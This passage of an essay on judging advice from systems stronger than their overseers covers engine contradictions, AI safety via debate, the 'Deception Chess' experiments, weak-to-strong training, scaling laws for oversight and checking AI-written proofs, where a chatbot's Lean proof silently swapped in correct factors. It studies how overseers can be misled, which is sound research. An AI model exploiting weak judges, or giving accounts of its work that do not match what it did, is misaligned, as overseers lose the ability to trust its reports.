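so at least one of them is off by half the difference or more. The check proves that there is an error and gives its minimum size, but it can't tell which evaluation is wrong, or whether both are. In one of the real cases, turning the board changed the estimated chance of winning by 69 percentage points.

A tablebase could identify the wrong evaluation if the position had few enough pieces, but the random positions in this test had eight, one more than the largest public tablebases cover.

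The recommended-move rule sometimes shows which evaluation is wrong. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, it put Black's chance at zero, because White now had a mating attack. A person can play through the attack and confirm that the first evaluation was wrong.

Strong players have lost games because of contradictions like this. Zahavy and colleagues describe the eighth game of the 2004 world championship match between Vladimir Kramnik and Peter Leko. Kramnik had prepared a line that his engine evaluated as winning. Leko's engine calculated for longer and found that Leko's attack won. Any modern program would find this quickly, but professionals still run into newer examples.

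Giving Leela eight times as many visits reduced recommended-move failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the failure. Fluri and colleagues also searched for failures with a genetic algorithm, which kept the boards with the largest contradictions, swapped pieces between them, made small random changes and repeated the process. Against Leela at 1,600 visits, it found up to nine times as many large failures as a random search of the same size.

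They also tested two versions of Stockfish 15.1, one with its neural network and one with an older, hand-written evaluation function, and gave each enough search to match Leela's strength. The hand-written version needed about 50 times as much search as the other. With that much, it failed less often. After recommended moves, for instance, the evaluation changed by more than 0.5 in 0.2% of positions, compared with 1.1% for the version with the network. When both versions searched the same number of positions, the advantage disappeared. Two programs of equal strength can therefore differ a good deal in consistency. (Stockfish's figures aren't comparable with Leela's, since Stockfish gives values close to 1 or −1 much sooner.)

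A program can also pass some of these tests without judging chess any better. Leela failed least often when the colours were swapped, probably because networks of its type always receive the board from the side of the player to move, which makes the two inputs nearly identical. A programmer could make any engine pass the rotation test perfectly by turning every pawnless board to a standard orientation before evaluating it, but the evaluations would be no more accurate on average.

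The check misses consistent errors. An engine that wrongly evaluates Penrose's position as lost for White will probably still evaluate it as lost after the recommended king move and with the colours swapped, so it would pass all the rules that apply. Comparing versions of the position with different numbers of bishops would catch the error. When Zahavy and colleagues tried this on a web version of Stockfish, it evaluated the game as drawn if Black had one dark-squared bishop and as lost for White if Black had two. These evaluations contradict each other because the second bishop adds nothing, but only someone who already understands the fortress would know to test for this. Wang and colleagues likewise had to know that the one stone they changed in a Go ring shouldn't matter.

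## Weaker players judging the advice of stronger ones

Kasparov needed only five minutes to accept the drawing line he had missed against Deep Blue, once his team showed it to him. Checking a line somebody else has found is usually much easier than finding it. A judge who can't evaluate a strong player's move may therefore do better with help from a second strong player who looks for flaws in it.

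### Two systems argue and a person decides

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to debate each other before a human judge. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, such as picking up a block. They can't show a robot how to do a backflip, but they can recognise a good one. On harder tasks, a person may be unable to judge an answer until someone points out a subtle flaw. That criticism may also be wrong, so the other side needs a chance to reply.

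In the proposed game, two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A person decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. After training, a system can answer without a debate, because it has learned to choose answers that survive an opponent's objections.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this holds. In their example, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice now switched to Hawaii, she would lose, because Bali would still be enough to refute her first answer. The debaters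 follow one line of disagreement until they reach a statement that the judge can check, so they never have to list every consideration about every destination.

"AI Safety via Debate" uses Go as its model for how a weaker player can judge a stronger one's advice. A novice can't judge a move that AlphaZero recommends, but another copy of AlphaZero can respond with the strongest countermove it finds, and the two copies can play on to the end of the game. The novice then only has to see who has the higher score.

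Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained a small network to recognise a digit from six pixels chosen at random, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Two players who could see the whole image then each named a digit, one honestly and one falsely, and took turns revealing pixels until the network had six. The network chose the honest player's digit in 88.9% of games. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2% when the pixels were random to 85.2% when the players chose them. When the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest player won only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Neither player could fake a pixel, just as a chess player can't make an illegal move, but arguments in words can include false evidence.

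### One line that settles a disputed move

An invented chess position shows how a single line of moves can be enough. White has a king on g1, pawns on f2, g2 and h2, a rook on d1 and a bishop on b2. Black has a king on g8, pawns on f7, g7 and h7, a rook on e8 and an undefended knight on d7. It is White's turn, and the judge is a beginner who knows little more than the rules.

Alice advises taking the knight with the rook, which seems to win a piece for nothing. Bob says this loses because Black's rook then goes to e1. That is checkmate because the rook attacks the whole back row, White's own pawns block the king's way out, and no white piece can capture the rook or get in between. The judge can confirm this on the board in a minute and needn't consider any other reply by Black.

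If White's bishop is on c4 instead, Alice can answer Bob's rook move by dropping the bishop back to f1, which blocks the check and leaves White a knight ahead. A judge who stopped listening after Bob's objection would get this position wrong. For this reason, Irving and colleagues let a debate run until one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind, even if the judge already feels sure. Unlike the earlier line, this one doesn't end in checkmate, so the judge has to rely on the rule of thumb that an extra knight usually wins.

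In general, if Alice recommends a move $x_0$, her claim that it wins has the form

$$\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\,\forall x_3\cdots\; H(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3,\dots)=1$$

where $x_1$ is the opponent's reply, $x_2$ is the next move by Alice's side, and so on. $H$ is the judge's final check, which equals 1 if the judge can see that Alice's side has won. Proving the claim outright would mean going through every possible reply. To disprove it, Bob needs only one reply that Alice can't meet, and if she is right he has none. Perfect debaters would go straight to the branch that decides the matter, so the judge would never have to see the rest of the tree.

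Irving and colleagues connect debate between advisers to a result in complexity theory. With perfect debaters, a judge who can carry out only short calculations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go is one of these problems if the rules limit the length of the game. With one adviser and no opponent, the same judge can settle only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

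*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxes the unrealistic assumption that debaters are perfect. It describes protocols in which the side with the correct answer does better on average, whatever its opponent does, even when its own computing time is limited. The guarantee covers only questions for which such a protocol exists.

### Debaters with the same blind spot

A debate between two copies of one program can mislead its judge. When KataGo played both sides of the won position that Wang and colleagues had built by hand, a novice judging by the result would have been wrong in two games out of five.

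Debate between two copies of a program works less well for ring positions, because neither copy would raise the objection that a strong amateur could prove on the board. Irving and colleagues wanted evenly matched debaters, since a much stronger one might tell lies that the other couldn't refute. They proposed using the same network for both, which makes them equally strong but also gives them the same blind spots. Part of their confidence in 2018 came from the success of self-play in Go, four years before Wang and colleagues first beat KataGo.

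Other moves are hard to debate because no short sequence of play shows whether they are good. A critic of AlphaGo's move 37 could have said that it gave away too much territory along the edge, and in 2016 most professionals would have agreed immediately. Irving and colleagues worry about this tendency to accept arguments for what people already believe. A defender of the move would have had to play out most of the game to answer the critic, and the result would also have depended on the later moves.

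Go and chess are also unusually well suited to debate. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss can serve as a debate about who is winning, but that few problems have that form.

### Chess advice from liars

In October 2023 Zane, a user of the forum LessWrong, proposed a test with human advisers in a post called "Lying to chess players for alignment". (Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend.) Zane worried that people may soon depend on AI systems for advice about AI safety without being able to tell good advice from bad.

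In this test, a weak player faces an opponent who would normally win. Three advisers, all better than either of them, discuss each move with the weak player. Two of the advisers are secretly trying to make the player lose. All three may explain their reasoning, but none may use a chess program, because they couldn't honestly explain moves they didn't understand.

*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game. The player, Alex, had a rating of very roughly 800 to 900, and the advisers were around 1500 to 1600. This left little room for an opponent who would reliably beat Alex and reliably lose to the advisers. By the Elo formula, an opponent halfway between two players 700 points apart scores only 88% on average against the weaker one, and the stronger one scores only 88% against that opponent. Zane chose a computer opponent, Komodo 12, and estimated its rating at 1200 to 1300.

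Alex won in about two and a half hours, but thought there was a 70% chance that aphyer was the honest adviser. The honest adviser was Zane, and aphyer was one of the liars. Aphyer had given mostly good advice to build trust, planning to betray Alex later, but the computer played so badly that aphyer never got the chance to.

At move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, and Adam, one of the two liars, both supported a queen move to d5. Aphyer, the other liar, privately thought it was the best move too, so he made up a worry that the queen would get trapped, and Alex played something more cautious. An engine later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so Aphyer's lie had saved Alex from a mistake. Nine moves later, Zane suggested a pawn advance that he thought would win easily, but it looked like a sacrifice, and Alex rejected it as suspicious.

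In a comment published with the game, Alex said that judging suggested moves was much easier than thinking of them. He recognised many good moves he would never have considered. This supports the idea behind debate, although the advisers made plenty of mistakes.

Max, who was new to chess and had trouble with the notation, lost the second game. His advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com, where ratings tend to run higher than over-the-board ratings. At move 22, one of the liars told him to take a rook with his knight. The honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder. Although the refutation was a single capture, Max was short of time and took the rook, and the computer then took his queen. Yet Max was sure that the adviser who suggested the move was lying, and once he learned that there were two liars, he correctly named the other with 90% confidence. Alex, by contrast, had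 won while trusting the wrong person.

Zane never organised a third game. One win in two games is consistent with any true win rate between about 1% and 99%, and the two games had different players, advisers and opponents. Neither player played the same opponent alone or with three honest advisers, so nobody knows how much the lies hurt Max or how much the advice helped Alex. Detecting a drop in the win rate from 70% to 50% would take around 90 games with liars and 90 without, or about 1,800 hours of volunteers' time at four people and two and a half hours per game. A later comment on *Deception Chess* suggests replacing everyone with language models that have access to chess programs of various strengths.

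The second game suggests a difficulty that a larger trial should look for. Zane noticed that the advisers could rarely discuss lines more than a move or two deep with Max. They argued from general principles instead, and the honest adviser found it harder to show that his principles were the ones that mattered. A debate only helps if it ends at something the judge can check, and a weaker judge needs a longer line to reach that point but can follow less of it.

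Later in November, Richard Willis posted *AI debate*, which invited forum readers to judge two chess positions, one with a written argument between an honest "AI" and a lying one. One reader who explained his choice picked a pawn move that turned out to be a blunder. Because readers chose to take part in a public puzzle, their answers can't be used to estimate a success rate, but the format takes minutes instead of hours, so a larger study could use it.

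### Training on a weaker teacher's answers

A weak judge's verdicts can also be used directly as training data, with nobody to point out the errors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. In one task, the model had to give the first move of the solution to chess puzzles from the site Lichess.

They trained a small model on correct solutions, then had it answer new puzzles and used its answers, mistakes included, to train a much larger model. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct solutions, to see how well it could do. If $A$ is the share of test puzzles solved, the performance gap recovered is

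$$\text{PGR}=\frac{A_{\text{student}}-A_{\text{teacher}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}}-A_{\text{teacher}}}$$

Suppose the small teacher solves 30% of the puzzles, and the large model solves 70% after training on correct solutions but 46% after training on the teacher's answers. Training on the teacher's answers has recovered 16 points of the 40-point gap, or 0.4, while a student that copied its teacher perfectly would recover none of it.

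When teacher and student were close in size, the student recovered more than 40% of the gap. With the smallest teachers, it recovered almost nothing. For any given teacher, the share it recovered fell as the student got larger. On ordinary language tasks, by contrast, larger students recovered more, often over half.

Burns and colleagues then tried several smaller steps. The small model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one still, and the largest model learned from that. This helped considerably on chess puzzles, where accuracy kept rising with the student's size instead of levelling off. It helped only a little on language tasks and not at all when the models had to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer.

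The experiment shows that a student can outperform a flawed teacher, presumably because the student already knows much of what it needs and the teacher's answers only bring that knowledge out. Burns and colleagues caution that their strong models had learned from text written by people, so human-level skill may have been unusually easy to bring out, and superhuman skill might be harder. The models are from 2023, so the result is better evidence about the effect of the gap between teacher and student than about what current models would do. The team could measure that gap only because the chess puzzles had known solutions.

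### Measuring the gap in Elo points

Comparing results like these requires a common measure of how much weaker the judge is than the adviser. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used Elo ratings. They took each language model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, as a rough measure of its general ability. They then had the models debate one another and rated each separately as a debater and as a judge.

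Engels and colleagues had two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds while a third model judged. On three of their four sets of questions, models with higher general ratings were better judges but no more successful as debaters, probably because a stronger debater usually met an equally strong opponent. On the fourth set, neither the judging nor the debating rating changed much with general rating. They call the main result promising because it suggests that better judges needn't fall behind more persuasive debaters.

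Their estimate is much less encouraging for a judge far weaker than the debaters. At a gap of 400 points, where the Elo formula gives the weaker side an expected score of 9% in a direct contest, they estimated a success rate of 51.7%, compared with 50% for picking an answer at random. The estimate already allows for intermediate steps in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one, as in the chess-puzzle experiment. It also extrapolates from straight lines fitted to the ratings, so the exact figure matters less than how close it is to chance.

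Earlier experiments had given mixed results. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debate didn't make judges more accurate on questions about short stories, as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts. A 2023 experiment with the same kind of questions found that it did. Its debates were longer, and its judges could ask questions but couldn't read any of the story, whereas the earlier judges had seen part of it. In 2024 another team found that both human and model judges became more accurate as the debaters got stronger.

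In the story experiments, the debaters' main advantage was information that the judge lacked. Irving and colleagues had recommended using extra information as a substitute for greater skill in 2018, when few AI systems were better than people at anything they could argue about. But a judge who hasn't read a story can learn what happened from the debaters, whereas Max needed chess skill, and hearing that a move was a blunder didn't give him any. The success of debate in the story experiments is therefore only weak evidence that it would help a judge who lacks skill.

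An Elo gap isn't enough to tell these cases apart, and it can be a poor guide to whether a weaker player can find a stronger one's mistakes. The adversary that beat KataGo played like a beginner against people, so an estimate based on general strength would have given it almost no chance against KataGo.

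## Moral and legal judgments, which have no final score

Max, who lost the second game of *Deception Chess*, knew within one move that he had taken bad advice, because the computer captured his queen. People who follow bad moral advice rarely get such quick, clear evidence of their mistake.

Suppose a healthy woman signs a document asking doctors not to give her antibiotics if she ever develops severe dementia. Ten years later she has severe dementia, seems to enjoy her days, and catches pneumonia. Her doctors consult an AI system, which advises them to follow the document. If they do, she will probably die, and if they treat her, she will probably recover. The doctors could not learn from either outcome whether the advice was right, because thoughtful people disagree about whether her earlier wishes outweigh her present contentment.

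### Seven tests and what they need

| Test | What it needs | Does the dementia case supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Result | An outcome that everyone counts as success or failure | No. People disagree about which outcome would be the success |
| Expert opinion | Experts with a record of being right | In part. Ethicists know the arguments, but no record shows whose verdicts are reliable |
| Later understanding | Time, and evidence that doesn't come from the system itself | In part. Opinion may change without improving |
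| Proof | Fixed rules and agreed starting points | Only for what follows from premises that everyone accepts |
| Search for an exploiting opponent | A way to tell who won, thousands of times over | No, except for errors that everyone already condemns |
| Contradiction | Two questions whose right answers must be related | Yes, if people accept the relation |
| Argued advice | A point in the argument that the judge can check | For facts and logic, but not for how much each value counts |

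Expert opinion was unreliable even in Go, where professionals' results at least showed who the strongest players were. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from a single ethicist. The ethicist rated how strongly each possible response to a case affected four duties, such as respect for the patient's autonomy, and said which response was right. The program then worked out a rule that fitted all her verdicts, so at best it predicted what she would have said. It needed one definite answer per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

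Later understanding vindicated AlphaGo's move 37, partly because much stronger programs would have played nearly the same move. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What was so great about Move 37* points out that people normally treat a commentator's judgment as final because nobody stronger is present to correct it. In ethics, people have not agreed on who would count as a stronger judge, even in hindsight.

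The search for an exploiting opponent is hurt most by the lack of a final score. The adversary that beat KataGo improved because every practice game ended in a win or a loss. Training an attacker against a moral adviser would require a similar signal, which could come only from plainly wrong answers, such as approving of an act of cruelty that the attacker had described in polite language. That training is worth doing, but it finds failures only in easy cases.

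### When a moral blunder would be recognisable

People could recognise KataGo's neglect of its ring of stones as a blunder because anyone could play out the capture, and both sides agree that a captured group is lost. A player who doubts that it was a blunder can continue playing from the same position and lose the stones again.

Some errors in the dementia case would be almost as obvious. The system might miss that the woman cancelled the document last year, or assume that the treatment would be painful when it comes as a syrup. Or it might dismiss her present wishes as irrelevant, then rely on them two paragraphs later to justify giving her painkillers. The doctors would recognise any of these errors once somebody pointed it out, without first agreeing on a theory of ethics.

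Now suppose the system has all its facts right and simply gives her earlier wishes more weight than a critic would. The critic may find the advice appalling, but cannot refute it with a sequence of steps that ends in something a defender must accept. Professionals could not refute or confirm move 37 by a short sequence either. Unlike the advice, though, move 37 affected a score, even if nobody could trace how.

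Legal judgments are harder to check than game results but easier to check than moral judgments. Lawyers can check an answer against statutes and earlier rulings, and a top court's decision ends a dispute much as a final score ends a game. But lawyers go on arguing about whether the court was right, and courts sometimes overturn their own rulings. Even predictions in law can be hard to check. A court can later find out whether a suspect released before trial committed a crime, but not whether a suspect kept in jail would have committed one if released.

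### Contradictions in forecasts and legal decisions

Of the available tests, checking for contradictions is weakened least by the lack of a final score. Fluri and colleagues applied their consistency checks to forecasting and law as well as chess. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI language models that were current in 2023, on 380 forecasting questions, most of them in several versions. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and counted scores above 0.2 as strong contradictions.

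| Rule | Strong contradictions, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong contradictions, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities only rise or only fall over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

If a model gives a 70% chance that women will hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035, and a 60% chance that they won't, the two forecasts add up to 130%. The contradiction scores 0.3 and counts as strong. The third rule covers quantities that can't fall, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest.

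The figures for Bayes' rule look worst, but the scoring exaggerates them. For two events $A$ and $B$, the score is

$$\sqrt{\,\big|P(A\mid B)\,P(B)-P(B\mid A)\,P(A)\big|\,}$$

Each product should equal the chance that both events happen. If one comes to 0.20 and the other to 0.15, the difference is only 0.05, but the square root of that difference is 0.22, which is enough to count as a strong contradiction. GPT-4's 58.8% therefore includes some fairly small disagreements and isn't comparable with the other rows.

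Fluri and colleagues also checked whether the models were answering at random. They asked the same question four times in identical words, and the variation in the answers explained less than a fifth of the strong contradictions between rewordings.

They then tried to make the models more consistent. When they instructed GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together, its strong contradictions under the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. Under the rewording rule they rose from 13 to 18 of 104 questions, and under Bayes' rule from 30 to 35 of 51. Those increases may be due to chance, but results on the other checks didn't improve. Training a system to pass the published checks may not make it more consistent in general.

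For law, Fluri and colleagues used a small language model trained on past cases to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. Each case was a list of facts. When they reworded one fact at random, the model changed its decision only where it had been close to undecided. They then looked inside the network for the fact it weighted most heavily and reworded that one. This reversed half of the model's findings of no violation, but only 7% of its findings of a violation. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the rewordings, and the researchers checked by hand that the meaning hadn't changed.

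The bail experiment is the closest to a moral judgment. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 real suspects and asked whether each should get bail, meaning release until trial. They then made ten altered versions of each suspect, changing only the criminal record to make it better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. At least one decision in each of these pairs must be wrong, whatever the right bail policy is.

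That conclusion depends on the premise that a worse record never makes a suspect more deserving of release. Practically everyone accepts this, just as nobody doubts that a rotated chessboard without pawns is the same position. But in harder dilemmas, people often dispute the premise that links two cases. A system might approve of never starting a patient on a ventilator but object to switching one off in the same circumstances. Many ethicists would call this a contradiction, since the patient dies either way. Others think that stopping a treatment differs from not starting it, and would see two reasonable answers.

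A consistent system can also make terrible decisions, since one that refused bail to everybody would pass the bail test perfectly. Fluri and colleagues found far fewer contradictions in the bail decisions than in the forecasts. They suggest this is because each suspect's record contained only a few facts, which a simple rule can handle. The models they tested are three years old, so these percentages don't indicate how often a current system would contradict itself.

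### What approval can't show

Another way to test moral advice is to ask people what they think of it. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in The New York Times column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred people rated both sets of advice on 50 dilemmas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, with no significant difference in nuance.

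An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by university students without telling them which were which, and the adults gave GPT-4's higher ratings. A published reply is titled *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. If that explanation is right, the raters were partly rewarding fluent writing.

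Even without the problem of style, approval measures how well the advice fits what the raters already believe. If 900 Go players in 2016 had rated move 37 against the moves professionals expected, move 37 would almost certainly have lost. If the same players had looked at KataGo's position while a ring was closing, without knowing about the trick, most would have thought KataGo was winning comfortably, which was also KataGo's own estimate. The raters would have been wrong in both cases. A moral adviser with better judgment than its raters would score badly when it disagreed with them, and a developer who trained it to win approval would train it to stop disagreeing.

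High ratings are some evidence against gross failures, since readers would notice advice to cheat a dying relative. They also suggest that people may be inclined to take the advice, whether or not it's good. According to Scientific American, the preprint by Dillion's team said that language models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The ratings can support only the weaker claim in the published paper's title, which refers to "perceived moral expertise".

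In *Should we take moral advice from AIs?*, Falk quotes the computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff, who credits language models with "a superhuman ability to evaluate moral situations" because a person can read only so many books, whereas a model has learned from most of the internet. Wide reading probably helps a system notice considerations that a person would miss. But KataGo is called superhuman because it beat the best players, and no moral adviser has passed a comparable test.

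### Mathematics as a middle case

Mathematics has correct answers, and a computer can sometimes confirm them, but many new proofs are too long or too strange for people to check quickly. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They covered 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of the model on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean version could contain errors.

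A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated the argument of one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had a Lean proof. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised fourteen more.

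Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had one by late November. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the rest to turn out to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some errors, possibly serious.

thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, is more optimistic. He argues that the model's own checking must be pretty good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and they would otherwise have found a lot more by then. This is a better argument than it would have been for KataGo before 2022, when hardly anyone was looking for a position that it misjudged. But he made it within days of the release, and checking takes longer than that. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field. He thought seven were relevant,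 and only one had a Lean proof.

A Lean proof leaves less to trust, but it doesn't certify the argument that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a school-level theorem, which says that

$$p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1$$

is never negative when $x\ge -1$. The theorem is true because $p(x)=(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and neither factor can be negative there. Bastounis and colleagues instead wrote a false proof that gave the factors as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. (At $x=0$ this gives −1, whereas $p(0)=1$.) They asked a chatbot to put their argument into Lean. It returned a proof that Lean accepted, but with the correct factors. Someone who saw only that the Lean version had passed would have concluded that the written proof was sound.

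Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. One step in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the corresponding Lean code needs five and reaches the bound differently. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

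A computer can confirm that a formal theorem is true, but people still have to check that it says what they meant. For most theorems this takes much less work than checking the proof, whereas in the dementia case it would be nearly all the work. A computer could confirm that the advice follows from a stated principle about past wishes and present contentment, but the doctors disagree about the principle.

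Mathematicians judging a proof that hasn't been checked in Lean are in much the same position as the Go commentators in Seoul. In late October OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists studied it, and they said they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it. That may take them a long time, but they know what would show whether the proof is correct.

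### Does good judgment on checkable cases carry over?

Some dilemmas can be checked, either because nearly everyone now agrees on the answer or because the dispute depended on a fact that later came out. If a system does better on these than the best human judges, it seems natural to expect it to do better on the others too. People already extend trust this way. A hospital choosing someone for its ethics committee, for example, looks at how well the candidate handled cases that others could judge.

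Chess supports the argument. The strong Leela network made far fewer mistakes than the early one in the tablebase endings, and it was also much better at whole games, where nobody has proved which moves are best. The endgame results alone would have been enough to identify the better network.

Philosophers have made similar leaps from games to ethics. Price and Vold, in *Living with artificial intelligence*, begin with a chess program that beats everyone and argue that, for safety, people should want machines to be "ethically as well as cognitively superhuman". *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans (2023)* explains the reasoning behind such hopes, which is that smarter agents might become more moral if moral progress resembles scientific progress and reflection can discover moral truths. The paper adds that neither the public nor moral philosophers agree on which moral code is best.

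*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them? (2024)* proposes a way to check superhuman moral reasoning in small steps. It builds a "moral graph", whose points are people's values and whose links show which of two values people consider wiser. A superintelligent system could add new values and links, and people or weaker systems would check each one. In an experiment, participants came to endorse values that others had judged wiser than theirs. The paper presents this as a sign that weaker judges can evaluate a stronger system's moral reasoning.

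That is encouraging, but endorsing a value afterwards is still a form of approval. Errors could also build up from step to step. If each step independently has a 95% chance of being a real improvement, the chance that all of the first 20 are is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. When OpenAI's researchers trained language models through a chain of slightly stronger teachers, the method helped with chess puzzles but not with predicting which answers people prefer, which is probably the closest of their tasks to moral judgment.

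The most direct objection comes from Go, where KataGo got stronger year after year by every ordinary measure and still misjudged rings of stones. In the programs that Tseng and colleagues trained from scratch, this weakness appeared early and grew as the programs got stronger. Tests on ordinary positions would have shown only improvement.

Let $a$ be the system's accuracy on the checkable dilemmas. Suppose that a share $q$ of the uncheckable ones contain something that the checkable ones lack, and that the system's accuracy on those is $r$. Its accuracy on uncheckable dilemmas as a whole is then

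$$(1-q)\,a+q\,r$$

With $a=0.99$ and $q=0.3$, this could be anything from 69% to 99%, depending on $r$, which nobody can measure. People can check a dilemma mainly because it is familiar or depends on a fact, so the dilemmas they can check probably differ from the rest in some way that matters.

The comparison with Go is imperfect, though. Large rings rarely decide a Go game unless an opponent deliberately brings them about. Dilemmas usually aren't designed to exploit a system's weak points, so its average performance ought to matter more. But someone who wants a particular answer, such as a defence lawyer or a user looking for permission, can choose how to describe the case. In the human-rights experiment, rewording one fact could reverse half of a model's negative decisions.

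The cause of the weakness may also be different. KataGo learned from games against itself, whereas language models learn mostly from human writing, including centuries of moral disagreement. They are therefore less likely to have blind spots that no reader shares, and more likely to have common human ones.

Go's fixed rules make the objection stronger. A ring-shaped group follows the same rules as any other group, yet a program that had mastered those rules elsewhere misjudged it. In ethics, people don't even know whether the principles that settle easy dilemmas also apply to hard ones.

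The biggest difference between Go and moral or legal judgment is that Go has one goal, so a program that improves gets better at winning, which means the same thing in every position. A system that improves on dilemmas with agreed answers gets better at agreeing with people, which may not be the same as being right. In the eighteenth century, a panel of respectable judges that accepted slavery would have treated it as a settled case, and a system that matched the panel perfectly would then have confidently and consistently given horrifying advice.

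A system that has proved unusually good at finding relevant facts, predicting consequences and noticing bad arguments will probably still be good at those things in a case where nobody agrees on the answer. Its record gives much less evidence about whether it weighs the values correctly.

An experiment could at least test how far good judgment carries over to unfamiliar cases. When researchers trained AlphaZero on blocked chess positions, its score collapsed if they withheld the whole Penrose family instead of positions chosen at random. A similar test in ethics would withhold an entire kind of dilemma from training, perhaps everything about medical consent, and then test the system on the cases of that kind that have agreed answers. This would be difficult with a language model, whose training text mentions almost everything. The test would also measure only agreement, but failure would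 be a clear warning.

### If there is no correct answer

Many philosophers doubt the assumption made so far, that hard dilemmas have correct answers which people have trouble finding. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics (2022)* argues that nobody can score a system's ethics with a set of dilemmas, since ethical tasks are rarely, if ever, well defined. It recommends talking about values instead. A researcher would then report which values a system's answers favour, as one might describe a Go player as territorial, without claiming to have measured how ethical the system is.

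*Taking Turing by Surprise? (2018)* argues that a superintelligence could not reach a final understanding of right and wrong, because people's answers to the question of how to live keep changing as they learn to live together. It also raises the concern that people who left the question to machines would get out of practice and become unable to think of better ways of living. Go players improved after the programs arrived, but they had kept playing games themselves.

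The method of Fluri and colleagues assumes that a correct answer exists even if nobody knows it. If there is no correct answer, the contradictions in the model's bail decisions prove that it broke a rule which nearly everybody who decides bail accepts, but not that it got a fact about justice wrong. That's still a good reason not to let it decide who stays in jail.

*A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment* warns against hoping for universal moral agreement and suggests that systems use reflective equilibrium, in which a person compares their general principles with their judgments about particular cases and adjusts both until they fit. A system could be better than any human at helping someone do this. It might remember every judgment the person had made and find the conflicts among them, much as an engine finds tactical flaws in a player's plan. The person would decide which judgment to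 give up, so two people with the same adviser could disagree about the woman with dementia without either having made a mistake.

### A "move 37" in ethics

Writers on machine ethics don't seem to have adopted the term "move 37", but several discuss the same idea. *Meta-ethics and AI (2026)* expects a superintelligent system to reason about morality better than any human can, without the biases and limited attention that distort people's judgments. It adds that if an AI system's ethics became alien or even incomprehensible to people, this would be a significant sign that superintelligence had arrived.

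Experience with games gives little support to the claim that incomprehensible moral advice is a sign of wisdom. Deep Blue's pointless rook move also made no sense to anyone, and the cause was a bug. Incomprehensible moral advice is about as likely to come from a faulty system as from a wise one, so it should hardly change anyone's opinion about which kind of system gave it. Move 37 was convincing because Fan Hui could explain within seconds how it worked with the stones already on the board.

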